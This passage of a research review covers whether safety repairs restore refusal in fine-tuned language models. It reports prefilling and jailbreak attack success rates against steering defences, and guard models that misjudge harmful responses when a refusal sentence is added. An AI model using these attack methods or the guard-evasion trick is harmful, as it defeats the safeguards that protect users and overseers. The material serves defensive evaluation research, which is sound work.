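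ROSI gave more protection to ordinary chat models, which it strengthened rather than repaired. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 95.8% of plain harmful requests before ROSI and 100% afterwards, while its WildJailbreak ASR fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a similar refusal rate of 98.2% but a much lower WildJailbreak ASR, which ROSI reduced from 14.8% to 1.8%. The effect was smaller in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where the ASR fell from 83.3% to 72.6%.

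These tests don't cover the bank's problem very well. When Abu Shairah and colleagues applied ROSI after ordinary fine-tuning, they measured only refusals of plain requests, and refusals hardly improved. They did not test prefilling on any model, and they recommend combining ROSI with other defences against jailbreaks instead of relying on it alone.

### Why plain requests reveal so little

A simple model explains much of this pattern. Suppose a language model refuses whenever some internal refusal signal $s$ is above a threshold $c$, and an attack lowers the signal by an amount $a$. The language model then fails on a plain request if $s < c$, and under attack if $s < c + a$. If every plain request produces a signal above the threshold, the ASR on plain requests is 0%, however small the margin. A repair can therefore make a language model harder to attack while its plain ASR stays at 0%,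 as SPECTRA did with the medical version of Llama-2. A repair can also bring the plain ASR to 0% with very little margin, as may have happened with the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model.

The law version of Llama-2 resisted TAP completely but not GCG, so a single margin can't explain all the results. Attacks may interfere with refusal in different ways, and repairs may respond differently. SPECTRA's push is proportional to a signal already present in the activations, so an attack that halves this signal also halves the push. Disguising a request could therefore weaken the repair along with the model's own refusal.

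### Steering after the answer has begun

Steering faces the same difficulty when an attacker prefills the answer. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested several steering methods under prefilling, on chat models that had not been fine-tuned and repaired. The methods included a constant refusal vector, CAST, and AlphaSteer, which learns a steering rule meant to leave harmless prompts alone. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Without prefilling, this model gave harmful responses to only 1.9% of the same harmful requests. The last column shows how many harmless but dangerous-sounding XSTest requests the model refused.

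| Method | ASR, short prefilled opening | ASR, 500 tokens prefilled | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
| Constant refusal vector | 42.8% | 87.5% | 60.8% |
| CAST | 53.4% | 86.9% | 6.8% |
| AlphaSteer | 20.5% | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

The constant vector made the model refuse most of the harmless requests, yet more than 40% of attacks with a short opening still worked. After 500 tokens of harmful text, none of the three older methods made much difference. Results varied by model. On Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, prefilling with a short opening succeeded 82.7% of the time without steering and 85.6% with the constant vector.

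Yang and colleagues attribute the attacks' success to fading signals. As the model read more of the prefilled answer, its refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless text, while its harmfulness signal weakened but remained detectable. Their own method, J-Anchor, tries to keep the refusal signal from fading. It measures both signals just before the answer begins, when the attacker's text can't yet have affected them, and uses the stronger one to set a target:

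$$z^{\star} = \rho\,\max(z_R, z_H)$$

Here $z_R$ and $z_H$ are the refusal and harmfulness signals, measured in standard deviations above their average on harmless text. At later tokens, the method compares the current refusal signal $z_t$ with the target and adds whatever is missing:

$$h_t' = h_t + \lVert h_t \rVert\,\sigma\,\max(0,\ z^{\star} - z_t)\,u$$

where $h_t$ is the activation, $u$ is a refusal direction of length one, and $\sigma$ converts standard deviations back into the scale of the activations. (The full method does this for several refusal directions at once, and leaves a request alone if both signals are weak at the start.) A signal already at the target gets no push, but one that has faded gets a large one. The researchers call this restoration, though they set $\rho$ to 3 for Llama, so the target is up to three times as strong as anything the model produced by itself.

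J-Anchor takes its refusal directions from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", by estimating how activations in the middle layers affect the model's final word scores. The choice of directions seems to matter less than topping up the signal at every token. When the researchers used an ordinary difference in means with a similar top-up rule, the ASR on Llama was 1.3% with a short opening and 4.5% with 500 tokens. They chose the settings for this version using some of the same attacks, so these figures may understate its ASR, but they are far below the constant vector's 42.8% and 87.5%.

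The direction itself mattered a lot in most models. On Llama, for example, random directions left the ASR at 49.5% with a short opening, but on Gemma 4 they reduced it to 0.3%. Random directions are very unlikely to have supplied a refusal signal, so any large enough disturbance may stop Gemma 4 from giving harmful help, perhaps by making its text incoherent.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) also found that refusal depends on activations early in the answer. When the researchers put the activations from a refusal back into the first half of the answer during a prefilling attack, the model refused 74% of the time. Random changes of the same size had no effect, and changes to the second half had almost none. The representation of harm at the prompt was fully intact, as it must be, because activations there can't depend on later text.

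Training a model to resist other jailbreaks does not reliably protect it from prefilling. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method designed mainly to resist attacks in the prompt. Across five models, it reduced the average success rate of prefilling from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate for Llama-3-8B was still between 83.5% and 87.5%.

Yang and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that SPECTRA would help much once an answer has begun. If the refusal signal fades as the model processes a prefilled answer, SPECTRA's push should fade with it.

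## Which tests can tell restored refusal from removed capability

When prefilling fails against a repaired model, the model may have refused, or it may have lacked the knowledge to help. Most published figures on repaired models don't show which happened, because they measure the number of harmful responses rather than correct answers.

### Why success and failure are unequal evidence

An accurate harmful answer is strong evidence that capability survived, because a model can't reliably give correct information it doesn't have. But the model may have guessed, which is easy on a four-option question, or the attack may have supplied the information. For example, when Yang and colleagues prefilled 500 tokens of a harmful answer, they gave the model much of the content. A capability test should use a short opening that contains none of the answer.

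A failed attack is much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester thinks there is an 80% chance that the capability survived, and that the attack would get an accurate answer from a capable model 40% of the time. After one failure, the probability that the capability survived is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1} \approx 0.71$$

Ten failures would reduce it to about 2% if the attacks failed independently. But the same strong refusal may block all ten jailbreaks, in which case the last nine failures add very little evidence.

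The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of test. A positive result is one that suggests the capability is still there.

| Test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | A low rate shows that the model will answer, but the answers may be wrong | A high rate is compatible with full capability |
| Prefilling | An accurate continuation shows that capability survived | The model may have refused partway through |
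| Jailbreaks | An accurate answer shows that capability survived | The attack may not have got past the refusal, or may have garbled the request |
| Knowledge questions | A score above chance shows that the model can still use some of the facts | Refusal or trouble with the format can also lower the score |
| Probes of hidden states | The activations contain information about the answer | The information may be in a form the probe can't read |
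| Causal interventions | Accurate answers after an intervention against refusal show that refusal was hiding capability | Refusal may work by another route, or the intervention may have damaged the model |
| Relearning tests | Faster recovery than in a model never taught the material shows that traces remained | Other data or stronger training might still bring the knowledge back |

Probes can give false positives and false negatives. A probe can learn facts from its own training examples, so researchers should test it on other facts and on a model that never learned the material. A negative result doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. Li and colleagues' probes did little better than chance on models unlearned with CUT, but brief retraining restored most of the knowledge score of a Llama model unlearned with the closely related RMU. A probe for harmfulness, like Zhao and colleagues' score,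 is evidence only that a model recognizes harm.

It matters whether a causal intervention adds information to the model. Removing a refusal direction adds none, but copying activations from another model, as Guo and colleagues did, could supply the knowledge the test is meant to detect.

### What jailbreaks do to accuracy

Even a jailbreak that gets past refusal can make a capable model look ignorant. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, demonstrated this with harmless questions that have known answers. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse school mathematics problems or multiple-choice biology questions, either through a system prompt or by fine-tuning. They then tried eight kinds of jailbreak and scored the answers. Their measure, the jailbreak tax, is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

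$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. Leaving out refusals separates the quality of the answers from how often the jailbreak succeeds.

The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of the mathematics problems. When a system prompt told it to refuse them, PAIR got past the refusal but lowered the model's accuracy by up to 91%, to about 8%. A simple counter-instruction in the system prompt got the model to answer with no loss of accuracy, and fine-tuning it to answer again reduced accuracy very little. Someone who had tried only PAIR might therefore have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't do school mathematics. Across the attacks, there was no clear link between how often a jailbreak got an answer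 and how often the answer was right.

Nikolić and colleagues found a similar tax in models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu, Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). They work at Anthropic and tested five of the company's Claude models with 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason at length.

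The choice of jailbreaks may explain the disagreement. PAIR rewrites the request, and if the rewriting loses part of the question, even a very capable model can't recover it. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, which preserve the question for any model able to decode it. They also tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result for each jailbreak. This makes sense in a capability test, where the aim is to find the most an attacker could get.

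Accuracy also fell more on questions that require more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it fell by 12.0% on the biology questions from WMDP, which mostly require recall, and by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 trained without the usual refusals fell by 40% on average. A jailbroken model may therefore recall hazardous facts correctly but make mistakes when it has to combine them.

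The repaired models in most studies are probably weaker than Haiku 4.5, so a jailbreak could greatly reduce their accuracy. Wrong answers from a jailbroken 8-billion-parameter model are therefore weak evidence that the repair removed knowledge. A fairer test would run the same jailbreak on the original model as well. If both models lost accuracy equally, the jailbreak would be the likely cause, but if the repaired model lost much more, the repair might have weakened the capability.

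### Judges that misread the answer

Most safety studies use open-ended harmful requests, which have no answer key, so a useless response can count as a successful attack. A classifier trained to detect harmful content doesn't solve this problem, because a response can be toxic without answering the request (*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, 2026). Manual checks in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) suggest that judges based on GPT-4 overestimate attack success by 27% on average.

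*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which counts a response as a success only if it is relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, and detailed enough to use, with any steps in a workable order. This comes much closer to measuring capability. But a model that answers incorrectly can still have failed to refuse, so a study of repair needs to report both refusals and correct answers.

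Judges also make mistakes in the opposite direction, which are likely to make repairs look better than they are. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues tested nine guard models, classifiers that label responses as harmful or harmless. They took responses known to be harmful and added a sentence declining the request, leaving the harmful text unchanged.

One of the guards, WildGuard-7B, flagged 67.4% of 282 harmful responses. When the researchers added a refusal sentence at the start, it changed its verdict to harmless on 37.7% of the 282, more than half of those it had flagged. Adding sentences that did not refuse anything changed the verdict on only 0.7%. A refusal at the end also affected a small version of LlamaGuard3, which changed its verdict on 39.1% of the harmful responses in another dataset.

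WildGuard's training data probably explain its mistake. Of the 21,286 responses to harmful prompts in the data, 10,651 are refusals, all of them labelled harmless, so the guard could learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. Two guards trained on a dataset with more varied safe responses were barely more sensitive to refusal sentences than to the other sentences. Feng and colleagues also cut the average failure rate in seven existing guards from 16.4% to 3.4% by suppressing a small number of internal components.

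This matters for repairs because a model pushed towards refusal might apologise and then answer anyway. A guard that based its label only on the apology would mark the response as safe. Researchers could check for this error by reading a sample of responses that contain both a refusal and substantial further text.

### SOSBench and the difference between refusing and not knowing

A safe response can also come from ignorance. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish ignorance from refusal with *SoSBENCH*, a benchmark first released in May 2025. It contains 3,000 harmful requests, split equally across chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers took the names of hazardous substances and other terms from laws, regulations and technical standards, added technical synonyms, and had GPT-4o mini write varied requests about them. GPT-5 judged whether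 each response broke a detailed safety policy.

Among 26 general-purpose models, the policy-violation rate was 84.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 50.3% for GPT-4.1 and 20.4% for GPT-5. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 10.6%, when it reasoned before answering. Specialised models were no safer, and Med-LLaMA3-8B, a medical model that a hospital might choose, had a rate of 75.2%.

To find out why some responses were safe, Jiang and colleagues asked five models to say, yes or no, whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the scientific terms in the request. If a model answered yes, the researchers attributed its safe response to safety training, and otherwise to missing knowledge. They concluded that missing knowledge accounted for only a small part of the safe responses.

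That conclusion is plausible, but the method is weak. A model's report of its own knowledge can be wrong, and being able to identify a chemical doesn't mean being able to explain how to misuse it. Testing models on factual questions would be more convincing than asking whether they have the knowledge. The way the researchers chose the requests does make a lack of knowledge less likely. They screened the requests on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and aimed to exclude any that got no harmful response from all three. Larger models would usually have enough knowledge to answer the requests that remained.

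SOSBench also includes a small test of unlearning, which shows that a violation rate is a poor measure of what a model knows. After RMU, the share of biology requests that drew violating responses fell from 93.0% to 87.0% for Zephyr-7B and from 79.2% to 57.2% for Mixtral, a larger model. One might have expected a larger drop for Zephyr, because Li and colleagues' version of RMU had reduced its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to near chance.

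The change is probably small for two reasons. First, the judge's instructions count direct compliance as a violation even when the answer is only partly correct, so an unlearned model can violate the policy with inaccurate advice. Second, the requests don't test quite the same knowledge as WMDP. About 37% of all SOSBench requests ask for harmful writing, such as misinformation, which may need little technical knowledge. Grading the biology answers for accuracy would show which reason matters more.

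### Restored behaviour without a restored internal state

A model can regain its old behaviour without returning to its old internal state. Glass, Tucker and colleagues showed this in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (August 2026), using almost the reverse of a safety repair. They edited the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to suppress refusal, then fine-tuned them on general instructions and answers. They estimated that only about 0.1% of the examples contained a refusal. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

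| Model | Original | After the edit | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% |

Refusal returned strongly in every model. If fine-tuning had simply reversed the edit, the weights would have moved back towards their original values. To check this, the researchers calculated

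$$\mathrm{rev} = -\frac{\langle U, E\rangle_F}{\lVert E\rVert_F^2}$$

where $E$ is the change made by the edit, $U$ is the change made by fine-tuning, and $\langle U,E\rangle_F$ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The result is 1 if fine-tuning exactly undoes the edit and 0 if the two changes are perpendicular. It never exceeded 0.79%. Refusal must therefore have returned mainly through other changes in the weights.

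This does not show that the models stopped using the original refusal direction. Suppose a layer has two inputs and originally wrote to that direction with weights $(4, 0)$. The edit changes them to $(0, 0)$, and fine-tuning then changes them to $(0, 0.05)$. The reversal score is zero, but the layer is writing to the direction again, in response to a different input. Fine-tuning in fact changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the refusal direction as along random ones. Glass and colleagues suspect that the old direction no longer controls refusal, but they did not test this by removing that direction again.

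If a repaired model still refuses after researchers remove the original model's refusal direction, it may be refusing by another route, with all its harmful capability intact. Researchers should therefore compute and remove a new refusal direction from the repaired model, and perhaps several, before treating continued refusal as evidence that the capability is gone. If a bank fine-tunes a repaired model again, it would also have to test the model's behaviour, because the model might stop refusing even if the repair in its weights is intact.

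### A comparison that could settle the question

A decisive test needs knowledge that is harmless, easy to grade and fully under the researchers' control. One option is a repair manual for an imaginary machine with several hundred arbitrary fault codes. Since nobody else has written about the machine, a model could know the codes only from the manual. Because the codes are arbitrary, knowing that code 47 means a stuck valve would not help the model work out code 48.

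Researchers would include the manual in the original model's training, then teach the model to refuse questions about it. They would fine-tune this model on harmless banking data until it started answering. They would then make a repaired model and an unlearned model from separate copies of the fine-tuned model. A fifth model would go through the same training as the fine-tuned model, but with a different manual of the same length and style, so it would know how to answer such questions without knowing these particular codes.

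All five models would answer the same questions, with three kinds of score:

- **Refusal.** How often the model refuses plain questions, and how often it refuses after a short prefilled opening that gives away none of the answer.
- **Accuracy once answering.** How often its answers are correct when it does respond, using whichever method gets the best answers. Some questions should require several codes, to test whether the model can combine facts. Four-option versions would help if a model refused mainly the harder questions, because researchers could read its preferred option even when it refused.
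- **Relearning speed.** How many training steps on half the codes it takes before the model can answer questions about the other half. The training would contain no information about that half, so any recovery would have to come from knowledge still in the weights.

The numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate the patterns we would expect under each view. Accuracy is for four-option questions, so guessing would score 25%.

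| Model and hypothetical outcome | Refuses plain questions | Refuses when prefilled | Accuracy once answering | Steps until the other half returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 50% | 90% | 10 |
| Fine-tuned | 20% | 10% | 88% | 0 |
| Repaired, with only plain refusal restored | 95% | 20% | 88% | 10 |
| Repaired, with the original's safety restored | 95% | 50% | 88% | 10 |
| Repaired, with capability removed | 95% | 50% | 25% | Never |
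| Unlearned, with knowledge hidden | 20% | 10% | 27% | 40 |
| Unlearned, with knowledge removed | 20% | 10% | 25% | Never |
| Never taught | 20% | 10% | 25% | Never |

If repair restores only refusal, accuracy should be 88% after repair. That view would be wrong if accuracy fell to 25% and never recovered. People whose goal is restored refusal could accept 88% accuracy, but they would want the repaired model to refuse as often as the original, including under prefilling, so they would count the 20% in the third row as a failure. People who want harmful knowledge removed would require the repaired model to match the never-taught model in both accuracy and relearning. The unlearned model with hidden knowledge would nearly pass on accuracy but fail after 40 steps of retraining.

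One drawback of an invented manual is that a model might lose facts from a single recently learned document more easily than knowledge repeated throughout its pretraining data. Researchers could reduce this difference by adding many versions of the manual early in pretraining. Comparing O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models with unfiltered models trained in the same way is more realistic but less tightly controlled.

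Refusing questions about an imaginary machine may also work differently inside the model from refusing real harmful requests. Nikolić and colleagues triggered models' existing safety training with harmless problems by rewording school mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, while keeping the calculations the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these problems. For comparison, they also reworded the problems to mention harmless subjects such as unicorns. Researchers could use such problems to measure a repaired model's refusal and accuracy. The problems would not work for the relearning test, because a model that had never learned arithmetic would differ from the others in too many ways.
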